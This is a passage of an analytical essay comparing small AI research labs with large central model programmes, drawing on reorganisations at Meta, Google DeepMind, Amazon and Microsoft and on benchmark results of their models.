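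The results are a reasonable argument for giving a new unit its own staff and a senior sponsor, although Amazon's lab had both and still closed. They are less useful for a lab whose discoveries have to go into a shared model, because O'Reilly and Tushman studied new products and services, which a separate unit can often develop and sell by itself. Researchers who want to change how a flagship model is trained need to work with the engineers who train it, and occasional meetings between their bosses are unlikely to be enough.

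### Hired or transferred, and on what pay

Amazon staffed its lab quickly by hiring much of Adept's team, and it also licensed the start-up's technology, including its models and datasets. The researchers had already worked on AI agents together. However, people who arrive as a group may be more loyal to one another and their leader than to the new employer. More than a dozen of the Adept recruits, including Luan, had left by the time the site closed.

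A company can instead transfer its own people, as Anthropic did with Krieger. They know the company's code and whom to ask for help, and if the unit closes they have somewhere to return to, as the members of OpenAI's mission alignment team did. But their old department loses them, and its head may keep asking for their time. If nobody has settled whether the move is full-time, a unit with ten members can easily end up with the working hours of six.

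A unit of ten also has few people with each skill. If only one member understands the training data, the work stops when that person leaves. Woodward thinks people should keep their speciality as a "major" and add broader "builder" skills as a "minor". He considers the idea that AI will turn everyone into an all-purpose builder overhyped. The minor probably matters more in a small research team than in a department, because an expert on model evaluation may also have to repair a data pipeline.

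Pay is harder to arrange when a team mixes outside recruits with transferred staff. According to Fortune (2025), Meta typically spread its largest offers to recruits over several years. Such a schedule can outlast the team. If a company spreads a researcher's pay evenly over four years and closes the team after 19 months, the researcher will have received about 40% of the money and can collect the rest only by staying at the company, perhaps in a job they would never have accepted. The contract should cover this case, since small research units often close.

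The basis for pay matters as well as the amount. If bonuses depend on each unit's own results, a lab leader earns nothing extra for lending an engineer to the flagship programme for a month, and the programme's managers earn nothing extra for testing the lab's idea. At *USA Today*, Curley replaced bonuses for each unit's performance with a common one tied to growth across print, television and the web. A common bonus encourages people to help one another, but in a company with thousands of AI staff, a team of ten would barely affect the size of the bonus.

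### Guaranteed compute or competition for it

In its launch statement, Amazon said it was keeping the lab small to "maximize the amount of compute per person". It did not say how many chips the lab would get, so the ratio depended on what Amazon chose to supply each month. A unit can either control a fixed share of compute or apply for compute project by project.

OpenAI's researchers have to ask top executives for computing "credits", as at other large technology companies, according to the Financial Times article *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development*. The reporting drew on ten current and former employees (Gülen, 2026, *"Code Red" memo triggers strategic reorganization at OpenAI*). People close to the company said that executives had often turned down researchers who did not work on language models, or had given them too few credits to test their ideas.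 The teams behind the image and video generators DALL-E and Sora felt neglected. Chen replied that combining long-term research with real-world deployment strengthened OpenAI's science, and that the company had never been more confident in its research plans.

A compute allocation that is too small can be as bad as none. Suppose a new training method raises a model's test score by one point, but scores vary randomly between training runs with a standard deviation of about one point. If the team does n runs with each method, old and new, the standard error of the difference between the two average scores is √(2/n) points. With two runs of each method, that is one point, as large as the improvement. The team needs eight runs of each to bring it down to half a point. If it asks for 16 runs and gets four, it will use up the compute and still not know whether the method works.

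Repeated applications particularly disadvantage long projects. If a project needs three successive grants and each has a 70% chance of approval, the chance of getting all three is 34%. Researchers will learn to propose work that produces results within one grant, even if the company says it wants ambitious research.

Guaranteeing a team a fixed number of chips costs money when the team doesn't need them all. Suppose a company reserves 1,000 chips for a lab that uses 60% of their capacity. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the idle 40% is worth about $7 million a year. Other teams could borrow this capacity if the lab can take it back quickly. This is technically manageable because training jobs save their progress at intervals and can resume from the last saved point. The company also needs a rule for who gets priority when both the lab and a borrowing team want the chips, or the borrowing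 team will gradually take them over.

A sensible compromise is to guarantee a team enough computing power for its ordinary experiments and have the team apply for the occasional very large run. Researchers can then follow up small results without asking anyone, while executives still decide on the runs that could delay the flagship model. The guarantee should be a number of chips for a stated period, because "priority access" means little if several teams have the same promise.

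### How results reach a product or the main model

A small unit can release its own product much more easily than it can change a model the whole company uses. NotebookLM started at Google Labs as a separate product. Anthropic's Labs team produced the coding agent Claude Code, which Anthropic says grew from a research preview into a billion-dollar product in six months. Both teams could build on their company's existing model without persuading anyone to retrain it, though they may still have needed someone else's approval to release the product.

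Gemini, by contrast, powers both the AI features in Google's search engine and an app with more than 950 million monthly users, according to Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. A new training method that improves Gemini's mathematics but makes its search summaries slightly worse would affect far more people than a flaw in NotebookLM. Each product's managers have good reason to resist the method until someone has tested it on their product's tasks, and a team of ten is unlikely to have enough staff to do all that testing.

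Timing is another obstacle. A change to pre-training must be ready before the company starts its main run or wait for the next model, while a change to post-training can arrive later. In the best case, a lab trains a specialist version of the current model and the flagship team merges it with others, as the K2-Horizon developers did with their five versions. A lab that works on post-training therefore has more chances to contribute than one that works on new network designs, even if the new design is the better idea.

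Work at Microsoft's AI Frontiers differed in the same way. Some members made software for AI agents, including the AutoGen framework, which could be useful outside the company's own models. Langford and several colleagues in New York worked on new training objectives and network designs, which matter to a company only if the people building its large models adopt them.

In his May 2025 memo at Meta, Cox wanted to give each organisation more ownership while "minimizing (but making explicit)" the dependencies between teams. For a research lab, making a dependency explicit would mean agreeing beforehand who in the flagship programme receives its results, which tests a method has to pass, the latest date for including it in the next model and which team pays for the final large-scale trial. Otherwise, the lab has to negotiate these things after the research is done, when the flagship team is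 probably busy with its own release.

Amazon's lab did research that was meant to build on the work of the larger group that made Amazon's Nova models. The lab also produced Nova Act, a service that lets developers automate tasks in a web browser, such as filling in forms and testing software. After the San Francisco site closed, Amazon kept selling Nova Act through its cloud business and continued its research on frontier models under Pieter Abbeel, who had helped launch the lab.

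## What happened when Meta built its main model team this way?

In the summer of 2025 Meta gave the job of building its main models to TBD Lab, a new core team of about 50 people in a division of several thousand. Meta's previous models had disappointed, but by the autumn of 2026 its best ones scored close to those of Anthropic and OpenAI. Over the same period Meta hired star researchers at very high pay, bought more compute and changed the leadership, so it is hard to tell how much the small team contributed.

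### Llama 4 and the first reorganisations

The third generation of Llama, Meta's earlier family of models, did well, but the fourth fell short in 2025. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, explained why in an interview with Kantrowitz (2026), *Meta’s Path To AI Relevance, According To Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth*. He said an AI company needs some people to improve its current base model and others to look for entirely new approaches, which he calls pathfinding. By his account, Meta had unwittingly used up all its future ideas on Llama 3, so it had no pathfinding work to draw on when it built Llama 4. He said it was behind on reasoning and on mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only part of the network.

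SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, gave another reason. It said Meta had put most of its capital spending into its core business, citing what Meta told investors in early 2025. Neither explanation concerns the size of Meta's teams. Bosworth's explanation supports protecting exploratory research from the demands of the next release, which a company can do with a small lab or by exempting some people in a large department from those demands.

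Meta first responded by splitting its AI teams into two units in May 2025. Connor Hayes led one, which was responsible for the Meta AI assistant and the AI features in Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Ahmad Al-Dahle and Amir Frenkel led the other, AGI Foundations, which was responsible for the Llama models and the work on reasoning, multimedia and voice. Meta cut no jobs but brought in some leaders from other parts of the company. Axios noted that Meta had already reorganized its AI teams in 2023, also to speed them up.

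Of all Meta's changes, this one came closest to changing only the structure. It could have made a useful comparison with what followed, but Meta dissolved AGI Foundations after three months, before anyone could judge it by a new generation of models.

On 30 June 2025 Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL). According to his memo, published by Fortune (2025), MSL included the foundations, product and FAIR teams and a new lab for the next generation of models. Alexandr Wang, then 28, became Meta's first chief AI officer as part of a $14.3 billion deal with Scale AI, the data-labelling company he had led. Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of the code-sharing platform GitHub, joined to run AI products and applied research.

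Goldman (2025) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet* that the memo also named 11 researchers whom Meta had recruited from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* counted at least 16 new scientists and engineers, ten of them from OpenAI.

### Four groups, one of them small

In August 2025, Wang divided MSL into four groups. The Information counted this as Meta's fourth AI restructuring in six months. The table draws on two accounts of Wang's memo: Outlook Business's *Meta Splits AI Group into Four Teams to “Accelerate” Push Toward Superintelligence* and Field's (2025) *What’s really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs*.

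| Group | Leader | Job | What TBD Lab needed from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TBD Lab | Alexandr Wang | Train and scale Meta's largest models | |
| FAIR | Rob Fergus | Long-term research | Ideas to try in large training runs |
| Products and Applied Research | Nat Friedman | Build models into Meta's products | A way to reach users |
| MSL Infra | Aparna Ramani | Run chip clusters, data systems, practice environments and developer tools | Much of what it takes to train a model |

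Some reports name a second person alongside Fergus or Friedman. ETCentric's *Meta Superintelligence Labs Continues to Restructure Groups* says Yann LeCun, who founded FAIR, directed its long-term research while Fergus handled operations. Capital Brief lists Daniel Gross, who had run the start-up Safe Superintelligence, with Friedman.

TBD stood for "to be determined". By early August, many of the star recruits were already working there, and its task was to lead development of the next Llama, according to PYMNTS's *Meta’s New TBD Lab to Lead Development of Next Llama*. In his memo, Wang gave it pre-training, reasoning and post-training. Few teams of that size control the whole training process of a company's main model. He also let it explore new directions such as an "omni model", which usually means one model for text, images and sound.

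TBD Lab depended on the other groups for nearly everything else. Wang described FAIR as "an innovation engine for MSL" and wanted to put many of its ideas into TBD Lab's larger training runs. MSL Infra was to supply the chip clusters and the practice environments for reinforcement learning. Friedman's group would adapt the finished models for Meta's apps, so it had an interest in what TBD Lab trained.

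Wang told staff that Meta had to organise around research, product and infrastructure. Because these are functions, most of MSL looked more like conventional departments than labs. Only TBD Lab resembled an autonomous lab, and Meta did not set up a second one to pursue a rival approach to its main model.

TBD Lab had about 50 people. That was less than 2% of MSL if the division had 3,000 people, but still about five times the size of a ten-person team.

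The team's freedom also had limits. Meta seated it behind glass panels in a separate space next to Zuckerberg's office. *Meta's new AI superstars are chafing against the rest of the company* (Tan, 2025), a New York Times report, cites two people with knowledge of the matter who said Zuckerberg wanted to keep the team away from the company's bureaucracy. The location also kept the team close to him. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Zuckerberg has said he took part in the team's hiring and operations. During a pause in recruitment that August, Wang's staff met weekly to decide which exceptions to allow.

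Zuckerberg said publicly that he set the team no deadlines. However, *Zuckerberg’s AI hires disrupt Meta with swift exits and threats to leave* (Murphy, Criddle and Hammond, 2025), a Financial Times report, cites a person who said Zuckerberg had urged the team to move faster and had struggled to agree on a timeline with Wang. Other insiders accused him of "micromanaging". Meta called the claim about the timeline "manufactured tension without basis in fact". Both accounts could contain some truth, since a chief executive who sits next door to a team can put pressure on it without setting a deadline.

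The new team, TBD Lab, soon made the difficult decision to stop working towards a public release of Behemoth, Meta's flagship Llama model, which had not performed as hoped. It turned to newer models instead. Having no old projects to defend probably made this decision easier, and that is the clearest benefit of a fresh start in this case.

### Status, pay and compute

Shengjia Zhao, a co-creator of ChatGPT, threatened to return to OpenAI within days of joining Meta and even signed the employment paperwork. Shortly afterwards Meta named him chief AI scientist, four people told Murphy and colleagues. Meta said that Zhao had led the science from the start, and that it had waited to formalize his title until the team was in place.

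LeCun kept his title of chief AI scientist but now reported to Wang. Chris Cox, the chief product officer, no longer oversaw generative AI because Wang reported directly to Zuckerberg. Meta said Cox remained "heavily involved" in its wider AI efforts, including its recommendation systems.

Tan describes an "us-versus-them mentality" between Wang's team and Zuckerberg's longtime lieutenants. According to Futurism's summary of the New York Times report, Cox wanted to train the new model on material from Facebook and Instagram, and Wang disagreed. They were arguing partly about the model's purpose, since Cox was responsible for products that could use it immediately, while Wang had to match the best models elsewhere. Separating their teams let Wang's work continue, but someone still had to settle the disagreement, and only Zuckerberg was senior to both men under the new structure.

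The differences in pay were very large, although the exact figures are uncertain. VentureBeat cites reports of offers worth $100 million to $300 million over four years. It also reports that Meta's most senior AI scientists may have earned more than $10 million a year, while first-year pay for some recruits reached $100 million. Meta disputes the $300 million figure, and *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* says none of the recruits it counted received such an offer. Even at $100 million over four years, a recruit would have earned two and a half times as much per year as a colleague on $10 million.

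People in the AI industry told Field that, despite the money on offer, some researchers had turned down approaches from Meta, particularly for TBD Lab, because they wanted an employer that shared their values.

A former insider told Murphy and colleagues that some recruits were also frustrated by bureaucracy and by having to compete for resources Meta had promised them, such as computing power. Meta responded that it leads the industry in compute per researcher. Even if that average is high, some researchers could still run short, because a large pre-training run can take most of a team's chips. But these recruits were supposed to have the best access in the company, and their complaints suggest that separating them from the bureaucracy did not free them from it entirely.

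More than half a dozen longer-serving employees announced in late August that they were leaving, including Chaya Nayak, after nine years at Meta, and Loredana Crisan, after ten. Mimansa Jaiswal, a research scientist at Meta, joked on X: "One more reorg and everything will be fixed." Meta considered the departures normal for an organisation of its size.

TBD Lab kept most of its people at first. Meta confirmed to Field that Ethan Knight was the only active member to have left by the end of August, because two others whose exits had made news had never started in the lab. The Decoder's *Meta's superintelligence hires left for OpenAI after only a few weeks* (2025) said this distinction "seems like PR hair-splitting". But it matters for judging the structure, because losses from the wider division could mean that people resented the core team, while losses from the core team would mean that its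 own members found it disappointing.

### The October 2025 cuts

The August reorganisation involved no layoffs, although Murphy and colleagues had already heard that Meta was considering them. In October, Meta cut about 600 jobs from FAIR, the product-related AI teams and the infrastructure unit, according to Axios. TBD Lab depended on all three groups. The cuts spared TBD Lab, which had just recruited Ananya Kumar from OpenAI.

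If many people in those groups did work that never reached the main model, cutting them may have done TBD Lab little harm. The cuts were riskiest at FAIR. According to Bosworth, Llama 4 had suffered from a lack of exploratory research, and two months before the cuts Wang had been counting on FAIR for ideas. Taking researchers away from FAIR could lead to the same shortage in the next generation of models.

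On the other hand, a larger FAIR had not prevented the first shortage. It had existed for more than a decade, and Meta still reached Llama 4 without the approaches it needed. Perhaps FAIR had been studying other things, or perhaps its results had no reliable way into the Llama programme. In either case, the link to the main model mattered more than the number of researchers. The August plan at least stated what that link should be, but Meta then shrank FAIR before the arrangement had time to work.

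LeCun's departure made it clearer that Meta's research was narrowing. In November 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg Picks Groupthink Over AI Godfather* (Olson, 2025) reported that LeCun was leaving after 12 years to start his own company. He thought large language models were a dead end and wanted to build a different kind of AI. Olson argued that Zuckerberg had given up looking for the next real innovation and was scrambling to copy ChatGPT.

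She was right that Meta had concentrated its effort on one approach, but this was not obviously a mistake for a company that had fallen behind. Language models kept improving through 2026, including Meta's. If LeCun's alternative eventually works, however, Meta will have lost the person best placed to lead that work there. A lab-style structure with several independent units would have suited his research, but Meta chose to build one strong team instead.

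### The Muse models

Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, about nine months after Zuckerberg's founding memo, and dropped the Llama name for its new models. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* presents it as the first of a family of models from MSL. The New York Times had reported a delay the month before, according to Peers in *Meta Tries to Light a Fire in AI Market*. Meta's shares rose 6.5% on news of the release, though the whole market was up strongly.

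Meta then released new models quickly. It launched Muse Spark 1.1 on 9 July, and *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* claims major gains in coding and in using tools and computers. Muse Spark 1.3 followed on 2 September, the fourth Spark model in five months. Meta released two larger models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, on 12 October, and a small, cheap one, Muse Ember, on 9 November. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) recommends Ember for the routine jobs that AI agents repeat all day.

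The testing company Artificial Analysis gives each model a single score, its Intelligence Index, based on tests of coding, science, knowledge and office work. The table compares Meta's scores with those of rivals on the same version of the index. "Max" is the setting at which a model reasons longest.

| Meta's model | Score | When | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 (max) | 62 | September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 higher |
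| Muse Wonder Full | 56 | October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 58, Claude Sonnet 5.5 56, GPT-6 Astra 53 |
| Muse Wonder (max) | 44 | November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 58, GPT-6 Astra 57, Gemini 4 Argon 50, Kimi K3.1 Pro 46 |
| Muse Ember (max) | 36 | November 2026 | Claude Haiku 5.5 36 |

The September result comes from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026), and the October result comes from Chen's *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (2026). Both of Meta's November scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026).

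Meta's scores fall from row to row because the index changed twice in that time, not because its models were getting worse. On 4 September, two days after the Spark result, Artificial Analysis (2026) added harder tests of office work and long documents and removed a science test that the best models had mastered. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced much of the rest, and 60% of the index now relies on questions or answers that developers cannot see.

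The choice of tests also affects the ranking. GPT-6 Astra scored 53 in Chen's mid-October comparison and 57 on the new version, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on both. Some of Astra's gain may come from different settings. Still, if the gap between two models can change by four points, Wonder Full's three-point lead over Astra in October means little. Wonder Full is also a different model from Muse Wonder, so its score of 56 does not apply to Muse Wonder, which has 44 in the next row.

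Meta's position therefore depends on the model. Spark 1.3 ranked third of all models in early September, but only selected partners could use it at its highest setting. Wonder Full was two points behind the leader in October, but Meta offered it only to subscribers of its coding tool, Muse Code. Muse Wonder, which any developer could buy, was 14 points behind the leader in November and cost $6.95 per test task. Ember looks better for its class, matching Claude Haiku 5.5 while costing $0.14 per task, compared with $0.41 for Haiku.

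These are good results for a company whose previous flagship had not been fit to release. They put Meta among the leading developers at times, but it did not consistently match the best. Bosworth acknowledged in July 2026 that Meta was also paying to use models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. He argued that having a competitive model of its own limits what those companies can charge.

Andrew Tulloch, one of TBD Lab's most prominent recruits, was leaving in September 2026 despite the lab's success, about a year after Meta hired him. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that he had put off his departure until the company launched its Muse assistant, and that his reasons were unclear. The delay suggests that he felt some loyalty to the project, or at least wanted to see it finished. Meta could still attract replacements. *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke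 Metz* (Fried, 2026) reported that Metz, who had also worked at Thinking Machines, was hired in August and would report to Wang.

### How much credit does the structure deserve?

In an email to staff about the August structure, Wang accepted that reorganisations are disruptive but expected this one to let Meta reach superintelligence "with more velocity over the long term". Goldman (2025) quotes him and two analysts in *Meta wants to speed its race to ‘superintelligence’*. Daniel Newman of the Futurum Group thought the recruits would need time to settle in before they could build more competitive models. Mike Proulx of Forrester was not worried by the constant changes, and thought a single aim gave Meta something to rally around.

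The nine months to Muse Spark and the quick releases afterwards are consistent with Wang's prediction. They would also be consistent with a simpler story in which Meta bought excellent researchers and a great many chips. When several possible causes change together in one company, a comparison of before and after cannot separate them, and at Meta at least five things changed:

- the people, with 16 or more recruits from leading competitors in the first wave alone;
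- their pay, which was high enough to bring in researchers who might not have come for the structure;
- compute, including the Prometheus data centre, which uses about a gigawatt of power;
- the leadership, with Wang in charge and Zuckerberg paying close attention;
- the structure, with a core team that had its own space and a direct line to the chief executive.

Meta gives the team's structure little prominence in its own explanations. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes a "ground-up overhaul" that began 14 months earlier, at the time of the August 2025 reorganisation, but the changes it describes are rebuilt training tools and a steady increase in scale. It attributes Muse Wonder Full's better results on unfamiliar tasks to its larger, stronger base model. It also credits "the work of teams across Meta". That fits TBD Lab's reliance on other groups, including the thousands of engineers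 who made its practice tasks, although companies tend to thank everyone at a launch.

Bosworth puts more weight on Zuckerberg's role. He told Kantrowitz that after Llama 4, AI went from one of Meta's bets to the foundation of the company, and Zuckerberg concentrated on getting all the compute and researchers it needed. If that is the main reason Meta recovered, it might have done just as well with the same people and chips in a reformed AGI Foundations. Meta has not been short of money. MediaPost's *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* (2026) puts its planned spending in the United States at more than $600 billion over three years.

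Llama 4 was also an unusually low starting point. Meta's old organisation had produced Llama 3, so it could do good work. Some of the improvement from Llama 4 to Muse would probably have happened anyway, once Meta knew it needed reasoning and mixture of experts and could see how its competitors had built them.

The structure may still have helped Meta recruit, in which case counting the new people as a separate cause gives it too little credit. It probably also made it easier to abandon Behemoth. But the separation caused resentment, and Meta lost experienced staff who might have helped.

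Some staff questioned whether Wang was qualified to lead the team, because Scale AI supplied training data and did not build models. The Muse results are some evidence that he was, although Zhao and the other researchers may deserve more credit for the science than he does. A structure that gives one leader so much authority depends heavily on who that leader is, and another company copying it could choose a worse one.

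Other companies' results are a further reason for caution. In late October, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places on the new index. Next was Gemini 4 Argon, which Google built through a large central programme. It scored 50, six points more than Muse Wonder. A separate core team of about 50 people may have been a good way for Meta to recover, but evidently not the only way to build a model at that level.

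## Why have Google, Microsoft and OpenAI folded small research teams into larger programmes?

In 2026, while Meta was building a new core team, Google drew its DeepMind lab closer to the rest of the company, Microsoft moved Langford's group into its main AI division, and OpenAI split up its robotics team. The general argument for such moves is that one large model, trained according to one plan, improves more reliably than a collection of independent projects. Each company also had its own problems that would have pushed it in the same direction.

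These units were small compared with the programmes that absorbed them, but bigger than the ten-person teams that executives praise. Langford's unit had about 50 people, and OpenAI's robotics effort employed about 100 just to collect data.

### The case for one central programme

A company that trains a bigger model on more data can forecast roughly how much it will gain. A language model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as training compute grows, so engineers can train several small models, plot their errors and extend the curve. For example, if the part of the error that training can remove is proportional to C^−0.05, where C is compute, then ten times the compute would cut it by 11% (10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89), and the next tenfold increase would cut what remains by another 11%. These gains are modest and expensive, and a lower prediction error doesn't translate directly into better coding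 or reasoning. But a finance chief can estimate what they will cost beforehand, whereas an untried idea has no such curve to base an estimate on.

A company that has fallen behind, as Microsoft has, has a further reason to prefer scale, because its competitors have already shown that it works. Ali Farhadi, who leads Microsoft's Superintelligence team, is building the company's own frontier models and describes self-sufficiency as a long-term mission, according to Foley's *Microsoft 2.5* (2026). Microsoft can probably get most of the way to self-sufficiency with known methods, more chips and better data.

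Dividing the chips among several labs makes each lab's model worse. If five labs each trained a general model on a fifth of the company's compute, each model's removable error would be about 8% higher than that of a single model trained on all of it (5^0.05 ≈ 1.08). Each lab would also be competing with outside rivals that had five times as much compute.

A large training run also needs a single plan. Suppose ten teams each propose one change to the next model. That gives 1,024 possible combinations (2¹⁰) and 45 pairs of changes that might interfere with each other. Small experiments can rule out the bad ideas and some of the bad pairs, but some problems appear only at full size, and the company can't afford to repeat a run of several months to find out which change caused them. Someone therefore has to choose one combination, and the teams whose changes are rejected have to accept that choice.

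A general model is also attractive because an improvement to it reaches every product at once, while a specialist team's improvement reaches only one and may become worthless if the next general model does the same job better.

This argument leaves out where the known methods come from. Reasoning and mixture of experts, the two things Bosworth said Llama 4 lacked, were research ideas before they became standard. A company can scale for a while on its existing ideas and those in other people's papers, but eventually it needs new ones.

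### DeepMind moves closer to Google

Google's biggest move towards a central programme was merging Brain and DeepMind in 2023. Both groups had been training large language models, which split Google's chips and engineers between two efforts. After the merger, Google had one flagship programme, Gemini, and less room for the two- or three-person projects that DeepMind had once favoured.

The merged lab did well for a time. Gemini 3 outperformed all its rivals in late 2025, and OpenAI declared a "code red" in response, according to Nolan's *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026). Google then promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June 2026, but missed that date and another in mid-July, and had still not released it by the start of August. At that point, its best released model ranked below models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese labs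 on Artificial Analysis's index.

Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the delays came from a failure to prioritise coding. One of them traced the mistake to summer 2025, when Google was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. If they are right, the delays illustrate the main danger of a central programme, that one wrong judgement about priorities affects everything. A company with several independent labs might have had one that prioritised coding. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, began in a small team, though it depended on a general model that was already good at writing code.

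On 5 August 2026 Demis Hassabis gave up the daily running of Google DeepMind to become chair of the lab and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously DeepMind's chief technology officer, took charge of Gemini's development, frontier research, and the Gemini app and developer teams. He reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Kavukcuoglu therefore settles any dispute over chips between exploratory researchers and the Gemini programme, and is also responsible for Gemini's release dates.

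Some employees saw the change as a loss of independence, but Google disagreed on nearly every point. The table draws on Nolan, Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* and Google's published memos.

| Subject | Employees' view | Google's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Power is moving from London to Google's headquarters in California | It is not, and Hassabis and much of the leadership will stay in London |
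| Independence | DeepMind has lost its own chief executive, and Google is partly absorbing the lab | DeepMind keeps separate leadership and research autonomy |
| Hassabis | Google had been moving reporting lines away from him for some time | He has an expanded role in science and long-term strategy |
| Reason | Google reorganises whenever something is badly underperforming | Hassabis can concentrate on the future of AGI while the company speeds up its other AI work |

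Google's assurance about autonomy is hard to reconcile with what staff heard the next day. Two people told Reuters that staff learned at an all-hands meeting on 6 August that some teams were moving from DeepMind to other parts of Google (*Race to regain AI model supremacy*, The Business Times, 2026). After speaking to seven people familiar with Gemini's development, Reuters concluded that the reorganisation was tied to Google's effort to have the best model. In April, Google co-founder Sergey Brin had told hundreds of employees that DeepMind must move faster.

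Google did not publicly blame the late models for the change, but Pichai came close when he promised in his memo to be "super focused on the areas where we need to improve". The two explanations are compatible. Hassabis may well have wanted more time for long-term questions, and Pichai may have been glad to have someone else running Gemini.

Dan Shipper, who runs an AI subscription service, thinks a disagreement about research was also behind the change. Axios quotes him as saying that Google had to catch up on coding, while Hassabis thought other directions, such as world models (models that learn to predict how an environment will change), mattered more to his long-term goal. A central programme has to choose between these for the next release, and coding is the obvious choice for a company that is losing customers over it. Whether anyone at Google can still get enough chips for serious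 work on those other directions will be better evidence of DeepMind's autonomy than Kavukcuoglu's title.

The departures from DeepMind are weaker evidence of lost autonomy than they might appear. Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of Gemini, and John Jumper, a co-creator of AlphaFold, left in the same week in June, before the reorganisation. Employees who spoke to Nolan said people left because of rich offers from competitors, frustration at being behind, and the hope of owning shares in a company before it went public. They also described burnout, and one engineer had been working 60-hour weeks "for quite a long time". People might have left a collection of small labs for the same reasons.

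### What the Gemini 4 releases can show

Eight weeks after the reorganisation, Google again had a model near the top. Gemini 4 Argon scored 53 on 30 September, level with GPT-6 Astra and 23 points above Google's previous model outside its smaller Flash line, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Google first gave the model to selected users, and on 13 October Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) announced its release to everyone.

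Three more models, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, had followed by 18 November, according to Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026). Carbon ranked first on Artificial Analysis's revised index on 28 October, nine points above Argon, but only selected users could try it. Neon ranked third in November, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

The new leadership can't take much of the credit for Gemini 4. Google had said by early August that it was already training the model, and Hassabis praised its progress in his farewell memo. Google must have made most of the choices about architecture and pre-training data before promoting Kavukcuoglu, though he was already its chief AI architect and so probably made some of them. The reorganisation could have affected later decisions, such as how much post-training to devote to coding or when to release the model.

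The 23-point jump also exaggerates how quickly Google improved. Argon was its first model above the Flash class in more than seven months, because Google did not release Gemini 3.5 Pro in that time. The smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash had already reached 41, accounting for 11 of the 23 points.

Google's explanations differ. It attributed Argon's above-trend result on an internal index to more compute and organisational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). "Organisational investment" could mean the August changes, extra staff for coding, or many other things. In the same month, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that AI had not significantly accelerated the company's AI research from end to end. But in late November Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the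 quality and pace of the Gemini 4 releases, as Faisal relates. He may have had the later models in mind. Either way, compute and AI assistance are possible alternatives to organisational structure as explanations.

Google ran Gemini as a central programme when it led in late 2025, when it fell behind in the first half of 2026, and when it recovered that autumn. The structure stayed broadly the same throughout, so it can't explain much of the rise and fall. But Gemini does show that a central programme can produce a leading model and recover from a bad year. Making DeepMind less independent did no visible damage to its models within three months. Damage to exploratory research would take longer to appear, perhaps a year or two, because the methods in Gemini 4 came from work DeepMind did before the change.

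### AlphaFold, a team that had finished

Many of the moves that broke up DeepMind's AlphaFold team happened more than a year before the breakup was reported, a DeepMind spokesperson told Randolph for *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*. Some members left the company, while others went to different Google projects or to Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company that DeepMind started to build on AlphaFold. The breakup looked connected to the leadership changes because the news came out about a week before them.

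DeepMind began AlphaFold in 2018 to predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. The team had an unusually good test of its progress in CASP, a regular contest to predict the shapes of proteins. Laboratories have already measured these structures but not yet published them, so nobody can fit a method to the answers. AlphaFold's second version dominated the 2020 contest, and two of its creators shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

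John Moult, a co-founder of CASP, was not surprised by the break-up. He told Randolph that DeepMind had picked a problem where it could prove, even to itself, whether it had succeeded. "They did it," he said. "What's the next mission?" Outside scientists also had practical reasons not to worry, because the public database of more than 200 million predictions and the prediction server are still available, and researchers elsewhere have reproduced and extended much of the work.

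Researchers still struggle, however, to predict how proteins change shape as they work or act within larger complexes, and how other molecules will bind to them. A company mainly interested in proteins would probably have kept the team together to work on these problems. DeepMind wanted a clear demonstration of what AI could do, and once it had one, it had other work for such capable researchers.

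AlphaFold is therefore poor evidence that general models make specialist teams obsolete, since no general model had taken over its job. If anything, it is evidence for small specialist teams. The project had a narrow aim, enough years to meet it and an outside test, and its results stayed in use after it ended.

### Microsoft and AI Frontiers

Microsoft's AI Frontiers unit, which began in October 2023 as a lab within Microsoft Research, fared worse. It was a compromise between small teams and large programmes from the start. Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* describes the lab's style as "freedom to pursue high-impact ideas" combined with focused, collaborative execution.

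The unit kept its shared code in a monorepo (a single repository), which included a working pipeline for pre-training models small enough to run on personal devices. Langford stresses how much effort such a pipeline takes, and Microsoft had at least four under development. If each of the four took a dozen engineers one year, Microsoft spent 48 person-years on something it might have built once. Some of the duplication may have been worthwhile, because a pipeline for very large models has to solve problems that a pipeline for small ones does not. Even so, Langford, who opposed the central programme's priorities, gives a good argument for central infrastructure.

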